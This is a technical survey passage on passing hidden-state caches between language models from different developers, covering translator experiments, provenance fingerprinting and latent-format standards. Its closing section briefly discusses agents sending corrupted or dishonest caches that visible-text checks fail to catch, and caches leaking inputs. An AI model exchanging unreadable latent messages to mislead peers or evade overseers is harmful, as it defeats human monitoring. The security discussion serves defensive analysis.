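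They trained the fusers on 500,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a general instruction-tuning dataset. The receiver in the main tests was Qwen3-0.6B, which averages 37.0% alone. In the text baseline, the sender wrote a short message for the receiver to read with the question. The table gives average accuracy in percent and average time per question in seconds:

| Sender | Relation to the receiver | Sender alone | Text | Cache-to-Cache | Time, text | Time, Cache-to-Cache |
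|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | same developer, earlier generation | 41.6 | 42.6 | 48.0 | 1.21 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | different developer | 32.4 | 42.4 | 46.6 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | same family, larger size | 2.6 | 45.8 | 48.8 | 5.69 | 0.40 |

Fusing the caches saves time because the sender doesn't have to write a message. On one benchmark, the Qwen2.5 sender took 1.3 seconds to write its message, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds. The large saving with Qwen3-4B-Base is less typical, because this base model often did not follow its instructions and wrote far too much, which also explains its score of 2.6% when it answered alone.

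The accuracy comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the caches. The prompt for the text baseline instructed the sender to write one sentence of background knowledge without solving the question, so the message could not simply contain the answer.

Fu and colleagues also trained fusers on practice questions for MMLU and tested them on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of it. A Gemma 3 1B sender raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 35.5% to 45.9% through Cache-to-Cache, and to 41.4% through text. Across the five pairs in this experiment, Cache-to-Cache scored an average of 6.2 points higher than text, based on the scores in their table, although they state the difference as 8.59%.

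### How much the other model contributes

The translator for the Qwen2.5 sender has 478 million trained parameters, about four fifths as many as the receiver itself. Training this many parameters could improve the receiver's answers whatever the sender supplied. Fu and colleagues therefore ran two controls with the same training data. In one they fine-tuned the whole receiver without any sender, and in the other they used a second copy of the receiver as the sender. The average scores were:

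| System | Trained parameters, millions | Average accuracy | Gain over the row above, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 0 | 37.0 | – |
| Receiver fine-tuned, no sender | 596 | 41.5 | 4.6 |
| Translator with a copy of the receiver as sender | 529 | 46.4 | 4.9 |
| Translator with Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender | 478 | 48.0 | 1.5 |

They conclude that the improvement does not come purely from added capacity. That is correct, but replacing the copy with a different model accounts for only 1.5 of the 11 points.

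Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, tested the same translator more directly by giving the receiver the sender's cache for a different question, much as Zhang and Emu had done with LatentMAS. They call the improvement over having no message the system gain and the improvement over the wrong message the pairing gain. For the translator that Fu and colleagues released, the gains in percentage points were:

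| Test | System gain | Pairing gain |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 15.44 | 0.42 |

The receiver did just as well with a cache about an unrelated question. This translator evidently works mainly as an extra trained component of the receiver, so its success is almost no evidence of whether Qwen3-0.6B can use Qwen2.5-0.5B's states.

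It is less clear that this holds for Cache-to-Cache in general. Wu and colleagues used the published recipe to train translators for six other pairs of models, but in 29 of their 35 comparisons the receiver did worse with Cache-to-Cache than alone. Those 29 comparisons can't show whether a translator that does help the receiver uses the message.

Fu and colleagues built a more complex fuser, which first converts the sender's cache with a three-layer network. With Qwen3-4B as the sender, it raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 37.0% to 68.7%. The ordinary fuser reached 51.4%, and the sender alone scored 76.6%. Fine-tuning a model this small gained only 4.6 points, so the larger gain probably depends on the sender. Giving this receiver messages about other questions would test that.

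### Hiding the question from the receiver

A receiver can need much more of the message when it can't see the question, because it has to get the question from the message too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *See What I See, Know What I Think* using two copies of Qwen3-4B, whose cache consists of 288 groups of keys and values, eight in each of 36 layers. When the receiver could see the question, it still scored 88.4% on the GSM8K arithmetic problems after the researchers erased all but ten randomly chosen groups from the message, compared with 91.7% for the full cache. When it couldn't see the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups.

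Their translator for different models, which they call dense latent communication, covers all of the receiver's layers and groups. It pairs layers at similar relative depths, converts each group with its own small network, and treats position encoding as Heo and colleagues' linear map does. Training has two phases. For 30,000 steps, the translator learns to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed from the same text:

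loss = Σ (‖K̃ − K‖² + ‖Ṽ − V‖²)

where K and V are the receiver's own keys and values, K̃ and Ṽ are the translated ones, and the sum runs over all layers and groups. For another 2,000 steps, it learns from the receiver's answers to mathematics and science questions, which the receiver can see in only half of the examples. The procedure thus combines direct matching with training on the task, the two ways of fitting a stitching map.

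Chen and colleagues tested all six directed pairs of Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B. Without seeing the questions, the receivers solved 82% to 91% of GSM8K problems and 64% to 82% of the harder MATH-500 problems. They could hardly have worked out the numerical answers without recovering the problems from the translated cache. This is much better evidence of communication than a gain on multiple-choice questions that the receiver can read for itself.

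The headline result is less informative. When the receiver could not see the question, the method beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 comparisons across tasks and model pairs, and all three exceptions were on MATH-500. But 24 of the 36 comparisons used multiple-choice tests. The text baseline scored only 19% to 28% on these, about what guessing would give, apparently because the Qwen senders' messages failed to convey the options or the answer. Written messages from a Mistral model, by contrast, brought a Qwen3-4B receiver to 75% on one of the same tests. Cache-to-Cache was at an even greater disadvantage than text because its design assumes that both models have read the same text.

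When the receiver could see the question, the gains were large, but it is hard to tell what caused them. Qwen3-4B scored 44.2% on MATH-500 alone, 83.4% with a cache from Qwen3-8B, 82.6% with one from Qwen3-14B and 79.6% with one from Mistral-7B. It seems unlikely that three such different senders contributed almost equally. All the translators had been trained on worked solutions to similar problems, which may explain much of the improvement, but there was no test with mismatched messages to check this.

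A similar doubt applies to an experiment with three agents. Two Qwen3-8B senders each read a document before any question was asked, and a Qwen3-4B receiver later answered from their translated caches. It answered 56.0% of HotpotQA questions exactly right, compared with 35.9% when it read all the documents itself. The translator was trained on about 20,000 HotpotQA examples, while the receiver that read the documents had no such training.

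The Mistral sender also allows a comparison between related and unrelated models. With the question hidden, Qwen3-4B's average over the six benchmarks was:

| Sender | Developer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | same as the receiver's | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | same as the receiver's | 74.5 |
| Mistral-7B | different | 61.0 |

A translator between two developers' models can therefore convey a whole question, but less reliably than one within the Qwen3 family. The Mistral cache did about as well as Mistral's written messages, which averaged 60.0%. The cache did better than the messages on the three benchmarks like those used in training and worse on the other three. The gap between Qwen and Mistral may have causes other than kinship, since Mistral also has a different general ability and splits text differently.

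### Models that have read different texts

In many agent systems, each model has read something the other hasn't, so no token in one cache corresponds to a token in the other. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a translator for this situation called XKV. It condenses each model's cache into a few summaries per layer, then combines both sets into a small joint memory with one entry for each of the receiver's layers. Every position in the receiver's cache retrieves its own update from this memory. The updates start at zero, so an untrained translator leaves the receiver unchanged. XKV has only 4.55 million trained parameters and adds about 6 milliseconds per question.

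Liu and colleagues ran it on every ordered pairing of three models from different developers, including each model with itself. Both models saw the question, and each got part of the evidence. These are the average scores over five datasets, with text communication in brackets:

| | Receiver Qwen3-0.6B | Receiver Gemma 3 1B | Receiver Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2 (45.4) | 43.0 (43.0) | 62.7 (56.3) |
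| Sender Gemma 3 1B | 51.3 (45.9) | 43.2 (40.4) | 62.2 (55.8) |
| Sender Llama 3.2 3B | 52.9 (49.3) | 43.0 (44.3) | 62.0 (59.4) |

Pairs from different developers averaged 52.5 and pairs of identical models 52.1. This is only weak evidence that ancestry makes no difference once a translator has been trained, because the scores hardly depend on the sender at all. Replacing the sender changed the result by at most 1.7 points with XKV, whereas with text, Llama was the most helpful sender for every receiver, as expected of the largest model.

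The same pattern would appear if the translators barely used their messages. The comparison has no controls in which the receiver works alone or gets a message from the wrong question. The translators were also trained on the tasks, while the text baseline was not. The grid has more pairs of unrelated models than any other study here, but it can't show that the models could read each other's caches.

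### Sending the states behind a draft answer

Wu and colleagues built their own translator, Draft-KV, to make the receiver depend on the message. The sender first drafts an answer to the question, and the software takes the keys and values from the draft's positions. Linear maps convert them to the receiver's format. The receiver then attends to them as a separate memory, and gates control how much influence that memory has. The translator has about a million trained parameters.

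The translator first learns to convey a text well enough for the receiver to reproduce it, then to help the receiver answer general requests. In a last stage, it trains on science questions with the loss

N_right + 0.1 × max(0, N_wrong − N_none − 0.1)

Each N is the average log loss on the correct answer when the receiver gets the right message, a message about another question, or no message. The second term applies only when the wrong message does noticeable harm, and it reduces that harm. This matters for the swap test because a receiver trained to do worse with wrong messages would show a large pairing gain even if the right ones didn't help it much.

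The table gives average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests for five of the seven pairs:

| Sender and receiver | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Wrong message | Right message | Draft as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.4 | 45.2 | 44.0 | 54.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71.4 | 45.2 | 43.8 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 85.6 | 45.2 | 44.1 | 87.5 | 79.4 |
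| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71.0 | 45.2 | 44.1 | 72.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B | 85.6 | 80.5 | 79.1 | 88.0 | 85.9 |

Here the gains disappear when the message is wrong and grow with the sender's ability, so the receivers clearly use what they are sent, including in the pair from different developers. Whether the sender and receiver were related seems to have mattered little. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B are about equally good on these tests. The receiver scored 3.6 points higher with Qwen as the sender, but about four fifths of that difference comes from a Chinese exam on which Llama does poorly.

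However, the receiver has to read something fairly simple from a draft. The sender ends each draft by writing out its chosen option in full, and identifying one of four options takes two bits. The receiver does sometimes correct the sender. On ARC-Challenge, apparently with Qwen3-1.7B as the sender, it correctly answered 24.1% of the questions the sender got wrong and missed 1.1% of those the sender got right. But when Wu and colleagues sent the states for the question instead of those for the draft, the pairing gain for Qwen3-1.7B on this test fell from 45.9 points to 0.2. Chen and colleagues' receivers did recover questions from such states, with a larger, nonlinear translator and different training.

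The unrelated pair did worse when each model held half of the evidence. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 32.3% of questions exactly right on its own, 42.5% with messages from Qwen3-8B and only 28.5% with messages from Llama. Messages about the wrong question reduced its score to about 15% with either sender, so it was using Llama's messages even though their overall effect was to lower its score.

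Draft-KV also saves much less time than latent messages are meant to, because the sender has to write its draft token by token.

### Results by kinship

Counting each direction separately, the four studies report scores for these numbers of pairs. The count leaves out a series of further Qwen pairs in Fu and colleagues' experiments on model size:

| Study | Two copies of one model | One lineage | Same developer, other size or generation | Different developers |
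|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 19 | 10 |

In 20 of the 30 pairs of different models, both models come from Alibaba, and in 19 of those 20 they differ in size or generation. The strongest evidence of communication comes from experiments that hid questions or swapped messages and found that the right message clearly helped. Chen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues report such results for 14 pairs, and an even higher share of these, 12 of the 14, are Qwen models of different sizes or generations.

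These models probably come from separate pretraining runs, so the results show that a receiver can use the cache of a model with a different base. But models from one developer may share much of their training data, their tokenizer and many design choices, any of which could make translation easier. The evidence for models that share none of this comes mainly from the Mistral and Llama pairs, which both had weaker results than the Qwen pairs in at least some tests.

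The only pair from one lineage, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, appears in a side experiment by Fu and colleagues. Caches from the coding model raised the Instruct model's score on MMLU-Redux from 38.4% to 42.4%, but they helped Qwen3-0.6B, which has a different base, more (from 34.8% to 46.1%). The Instruct model gained most from a sender outside its lineage, reaching 59.2% with a cache from Qwen3-4B-Base. Common ancestry evidently gave no advantage here, though the coding model is weak at this exam and the experiment had no swapped messages. A fair test would give one receiver caches from a related model and an unrelated model of equal ability, with the same translator and training for both.

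### The cost of connecting many models

A translator works in one direction between two particular models. Connecting n models in every direction takes n(n − 1) translators. The alternative is a common cache space, with one map into it and one map out of it for each model, or 2n maps in all. Fu and colleagues report that fully training a translator took 45 to 54 GPU hours. They reached about the same accuracy after 300 of the 1,929 steps, which took 7 to 8 hours. At the average of these figures, the totals would be:

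| Models | Pairwise translators | Maps through a common space | GPU hours for pairwise translators, full training | GPU hours, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 300 | 50 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 4,400 | 690 |
| 20 | 380 | 40 | 18,800 | 2,900 |

The common space needs fewer parts once there are more than three models. These figures are for models with at most 4 billion parameters and would be higher for larger models. The translators also take up storage. At 478 million parameters each, 90 of them would total 43 billion parameters, while 90 interfaces of Draft-KV's size would total about 95 million.

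In January 2026, Dery and colleagues proposed aligning models' caches in a common space. Liu and colleagues say this method assumes that both models have read overlapping text. Fu and colleagues tried the idea with two senders and two receivers, in the experiment that included the pair from one lineage. With the coding model's cache, Qwen3-0.6B reached 46.1% through the common space and 46.9% through a dedicated translator. With Qwen3-4B-Base's cache, it reached 51.2% and 60.7%. Sharing a space may therefore reduce accuracy more when the sender's cache is more useful, but two senders are too few to tell. Fu and colleagues don't report what resources the joint training required.

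Sending a translated cache takes far more data than sending text. Chen and colleagues estimate that the cache takes up 27 to 30 megabytes per question, compared with 3 to 4 kilobytes for a written message.

Updating one of n models affects 2(n − 1) pairwise translators, or 18 in a group of ten, but only two maps if the models translate through a common space. Nobody seems to have tested a translator after one of its models changed, so it is unclear how often translators would need retraining. The adapter that Deng and colleagues trained on one Qwen model's caches also worked with those of its instruction-tuned version, but it failed with the versions given continued pretraining. A translator might likewise work after light fine-tuning but fail after long further training. If it failed, developers could continue training it instead of starting again. This might take little time, since new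 translators learn most of what they need in the first few hundred steps.

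## Open-weight base models as shared standards across developers

Translators take a lot of resources, partly because each one connects only two models. Companies that start from the same base model might not need them. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights for download, and every company that builds on it inherits the same units, scales and coordinates. A popular enough base model could therefore become a common internal format without anyone designing it as one.

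### How many models share a base

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, track about 1,500 open language models and count the new derivatives of these models that appear on Hugging Face each month. The developers' shares have changed quickly:

| Developer of the base | Earlier share of new derivatives | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1% (January 2024) | 69% |
| Meta (Llama) | 44% (August 2024, its peak) | 11% |
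| Mistral | 57% (December 2023, its peak) | at most 4% |

Chinese developers together had 70% in February 2026, so DeepSeek had at most about 2%. People mostly use DeepSeek's models without modifying them. The company accounts for 47% of tracked downloads of models with more than 250 billion parameters, which few other developers can afford to fine-tune.

The count relies on a tag where uploaders name the parent model. Lambert and Brand include small add-ons such as LoRA adapters, but leave out models with five or fewer downloads and copies repackaged for use on personal computers. The tag is optional and nobody checks it. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) cite a measurement showing that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face name no parent. The count also misses models that companies tune and keep private.

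Qwen's many sizes and generations also probably belong to different lineages, so the 69% of new derivatives built on Qwen probably don't all share an internal format. The small models collected for *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) include 13 derived from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11 from Qwen2-1.5B and 9 from Qwen3-1.7B. If two companies each chose a base at random in proportion to the February shares, both would choose Qwen about 48% of the time. If Qwen's share were spread evenly over 20 separately pretrained models, they would choose the same Qwen model about 2% of the time. The real chance is higher because a few sizes are especially popular, but it is far below 48%.

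Some well-known commercial developers build on another company's base model. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which are named after the model families they were built on. Because these two models come from different lineages, a method for reading one's internal states is a better candidate for direct reuse on another company's model from the same lineage than on the other DeepSeek model.

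### Copying an architecture and inheriting weights

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 study of Hugging Face, counts a model as derived from another only if it reuses the other's weights, not just its architecture or code. Models often share an architecture without sharing weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 141 have no common ancestor. OpenLLaMA, for example, has weight matrices of the same shape as Llama's, but its developers trained it from scratch.

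Developers can also reuse a model's weights in a different architecture. Alibaba made Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B from the smaller Qwen-1.8B by upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only some of several feed-forward parts. Zhu and colleagues also traced each layer of Llama 3.2 3B to a layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This confirms that the two models, which were the main sender and receiver in Ramesh and Li's activation experiments, were related.

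A pruned or upcycled relative of a model may be better suited to exchanging latent messages with it than an unrelated model of the same shape, but the software needs a mapping between their corresponding layers and positions.

### Testing for common descent

When a developer doesn't disclose a model's parent, researchers can look for traces of it in the weights. Zhu and colleagues use the order of the hidden units, which a descendant inherits and which is random in separately trained models. Their test pairs up the units of two models by the similarity of their incoming weights, as in permutation alignment. It then checks whether partners occupy the same positions. For a layer with h units, where unit i and its partner are d_i positions apart, the rank correlation is

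r = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (h(h² − 1))

Suppose each layer has five units. If units 1 to 5 of one model match units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 of the other, only the last two are swapped and r is 0.9. If they match units 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3, r is −0.1. With thousands of units, even a modest correlation would be very unlikely by chance. The test converts each layer's r into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that high if the models were independent, and then combines the p-values from all layers.

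The p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs. One pair was Llama 2 7B and Llemma, a mathematics model trained on another 750 billion tokens. When four unrelated models were compared with Llama 2 7B, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Zhu and colleagues also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random weights, and the test did not identify them as related. It did link Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

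Someone can hide a model's origin from this test by reordering the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test for the feed-forward parts of most current models, where the outputs of two matrices are multiplied unit by unit. A reordering that preserves the model's function should reorder both matrices in the same way. The second test matches units between the two models twice, once using each matrix's outputs, and checks whether the two matchings agree.

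Comparing outputs is less reliable. Llama 2 7B's next-token predictions are closer to those of the first Llama, which was trained separately, than to those of CodeLlama, which was built from Llama 2 7B. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) also warn in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* that models of different origin can give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions.

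Zhang and Goldstein's own method, MDIR, starts with the input vectors of the tokens that two models share. It finds the best rotation from one model's vectors to the other's, as the Procrustes method does, and tests whether the result is close to no rotation at all, or to a mere reordering. They compared five methods on LeaFBench, a collection of models with known ancestry:

| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Related pairs found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
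|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | how gradients respond to changes in the input | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | hidden states for the same inputs | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | products of weight matrices | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| PDF | spread of the attention weights in each layer | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MDIR | token vectors, then other weights | 100% | 100% |

The perfect score comes from the method's developers, and new models may be harder than those in the benchmark. Bin Adil and Aamir are cautious about the results of their own tool, modelDNA, which reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model of about 15 gigabytes. It identified the right parent for 13 of 13 models and raised no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairs, though with so few pairs, a false-alarm rate of up to about 3% is still plausible. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

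All these tests count a model as independently trained if it learned only from another model's outputs, as in distillation. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents another such test and notes that the test's score doesn't establish who owns a model or which of two related models came first.

A positive result on a provenance test also doesn't mean that one model can read the other's states. Developers want these tests to keep working after long further training. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool recognised a Qwen2.5-Coder model as a descendant of Qwen2.5 with a probability of at least 0.97, yet in Deng and colleagues' experiment, the cache of a smaller Qwen2.5-Coder model was useless to an adapter trained on its relative's caches. Zhang and Goldstein also count two models as related if they share only their random starting weights, which was rarely enough even for averaging. A provenance test can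 rule out pairs that aren't worth trying, but a developer still has to test the rest with real messages.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

In July 2025, Yoon and colleagues claimed that Huawei had made its Pangu Pro MoE model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, although Huawei presented it as trained from scratch. Their evidence was the PDF fingerprint. They calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of the query, key, value and output matrices at every layer, which gave four curves over the depth of each model. They then rescaled each curve to the same mean and spread and measured the correlation between the two models' curves.

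The correlations were 0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward weights showed similar patterns. Huawei denied the claim. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group's analysis then disappeared from its public repository, and no neutral party could rerun it.

The correlation is unusually high, but it is weaker evidence than a match between thousands of individual units. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so two curves can correlate strongly by following the same broad trend. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 between different Qwen models. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later compared several fingerprints on more than 110 pairs. It found that PDF scores for independently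 developed models overlap with those for different sizes in one series, though the measure does give high scores to models with a common base. The measure also performed well on LeaFBench, so the claim is plausible, but this evidence does not prove it.

Even if the claim is true, direct reuse between Pangu and Qwen would probably work poorly. Pangu was trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to its documentation. It also uses a different tokenizer from Qwen, and its feed-forward layers have a different structure.

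### What a latent standard must specify

Naming a base model isn't enough to tell a receiver how to use a message. A working standard would have to settle at least these points:

| What to specify | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the weights | An update can keep the model's name and size but change how it reads a cache |
| Tokenizer and special markers | Position 500 may hold a different piece of text in each model |
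| Layer | States from different depths look alike to the software but encode different things |
| Position encoding | The same key has different values at another position or base frequency |
| Numerical precision | Rounding changes both the weights that write a cache and the cache itself |
| Preceding text | A cache also reflects the instructions and documents that came before |
| Permitted distance from the base | Descendants become harder to read after enough further training |

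Rounding a model's weights can matter as much as fine-tuning it. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a cosine of 0.998 between the weights of Mistral 7B and those of a copy rounded to about 4 bits per weight. The rounded copy was further from its original than a lightly fine-tuned Llama 2 model was from its parent, where the cosine was 0.9998. Rounding a cache can also make it less useful. In tests by Shi and colleagues, receivers recovered an average of 33% of the benefit of a set of documents from 4-bit caches, compared with 46% from uncompressed ones, even though each model read its own caches.

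The permitted distance is the hardest part to specify. The number of training tokens is a poor guide, as Qwen2.5's code and mathematics versions showed. Weight cosines are easy to calculate, but nobody seems to have established the value below which reuse fails. That value probably depends on the kind of training, the task and the length of the text. A standard could instead require a practical test like Deng and colleagues' missing-fact task, with the same kinds of controls. The two companies would have to repeat the test after each update.

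vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, reuse a cache only if the model and all the preceding text are the same, according to Shi and colleagues. Several commercial services offer the same feature. DroidSpeak can reuse a cache across different models, but its developers had to determine which layers to recompute for each pair.

Agent protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent were designed for text, files and structured data, and neither appears to define a format for hidden states or caches. The closest thing to a specification in recent research is the signed record that Brito and Baquero attach to each cache in *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026). The record identifies the agent, model and session that produced the cache, gives the format of its numbers, and includes a code that changes if anyone alters those numbers. Such a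 record would cover several rows of the table, but it sets no limit on how far the sender and receiver may differ.

### Four agents, six pairs

Suppose four companies run agents that work together on a long contract. Agent A is Qwen3-8B, which the first company fine-tuned on legal text and published. Agent B is a version of A that the second company fine-tuned further for accounting. Agent C is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and agent D is a closed model that the others can reach only through an API, which accepts a prompt and returns an answer.

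| Pair | Relationship | Most direct channel to try |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | same lineage | direct reuse |
| A and C | different developers' bases | translator |
| B and C | different developers' bases | translator |
| A and D | no access to D's internal states | text |
| B and D | no access to D's internal states | text |
| C and D | no access to D's internal states | text |

A and B have the best chance of reading each other's internal states. Qwen3-8B kept most of its score when it used the cache of a DeepSeek model descended from the same base, so different ownership does not by itself prevent sharing. The companies would still have to agree on the points in the previous table and test the result in each direction. If training on accounting text had made B very different from A, they could let B recompute some layers or have the models exchange text instead.

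Connecting C to A or B is riskier than C's specifications suggest, because its hidden states are the same length as Qwen3-8B's. Software could insert a raw state from A or B into C without raising an error, and C would answer badly. Communicating in both directions between C and each Qwen descendant takes four translators, but the companies may need to train only two from scratch if those made for A also work for B.

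D is limited to text because of how its developer provides access. Its internal states may be usable, and D could even be an undisclosed descendant of Qwen3-8B. The other companies can't run a weight-based test to find out, and knowing wouldn't help them, because they can't insert a cache through the API. Some APIs store caches for repeated prompts, but the provider keeps them on its own computers for use with the same model. D's developer could change this by accepting messages in a published format and running a translator on its own side, but it might not want to expose its model's internal states.

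Direct reuse may not save time even between A and B. Brito and Baquero's agents, which all ran Qwen3-4B, passed on about 279 megabytes of cache per question. Sending that much between two companies over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two seconds, so B would finish sooner by reading the text itself if the document is short. Sending a cache makes more sense when both agents run in the same data centre, or when A has read something very long.

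### Advantages and risks of a common base

The potential savings are large because exact matching wastes so much work. Shi and colleagues cite a commercial document-search service in which ordinary caching could serve only 8% of requests, and the system had to reprocess 75% of the retrieved passages. If several companies shared caches among models descended from the same base, each company's agents could also reuse work on passages that another company's agent had already processed. A new agent from that lineage could join without a translator for every existing agent, provided it passed the compatibility test.

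Sharing caches might also help agents answer questions when each has read only part of the evidence. Brito and Baquero compared written messages with full caches on 65 such questions. The system got 15 exactly right with written messages and 22 with caches, though the difference is statistically uncertain. All the agents were copies of one model, so a group of different descendants of a base model would probably gain less.

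A shared base would also make every participant dependent on the company that trained it. That company could change the licence for its next model, stop publishing weights or switch to a new architecture. The most popular source of bases has already changed from Mistral to Meta to Alibaba since late 2023. Companies that had standardised on a Mistral model would now have to choose between keeping an outdated base and moving to a new format. Successive generations of models from the same supplier may also be incompatible.

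Drift is a problem even without a new generation of base models. Each company has commercial reasons to keep training its own model, and that training gradually weakens the compatibility that made the common base attractive. The models may also drift from one another faster than from the base. If two companies' changes are equally large and point in unrelated directions, their models are about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the base. A limit on distance from the base would have to allow for this larger gap between models.

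A shared base can also spread its faults. If the base misreads a certain kind of clause, A and B may both misread it, and their agreement would give false reassurance. Models built on the same base may also pass on unwanted traits when one trains on another's outputs, as in subliminal learning. Using different bases reduces these risks but doesn't remove them, because separately trained models often learn from similar text.

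Finally, a company that receives a cache can't check it by reading it. The sender may attach a written summary, but the receiver can't tell from the summary whether it matches the numbers. Brito and Baquero found that checking the visible text failed to protect the receiver from corrupted caches. Checking caches against a signed record detected every altered one in their tests and accepted every genuine one. But the signature only proves that nobody changed the cache after the sender signed it, so it is still valid if the sender is faulty or dishonest. The cache may also disclose more than the sender intended, since other researchers have recovered information about a model's input from its hidden states. Companies that don't trust each other therefore have a reason to keep using text even when their models are compatible.
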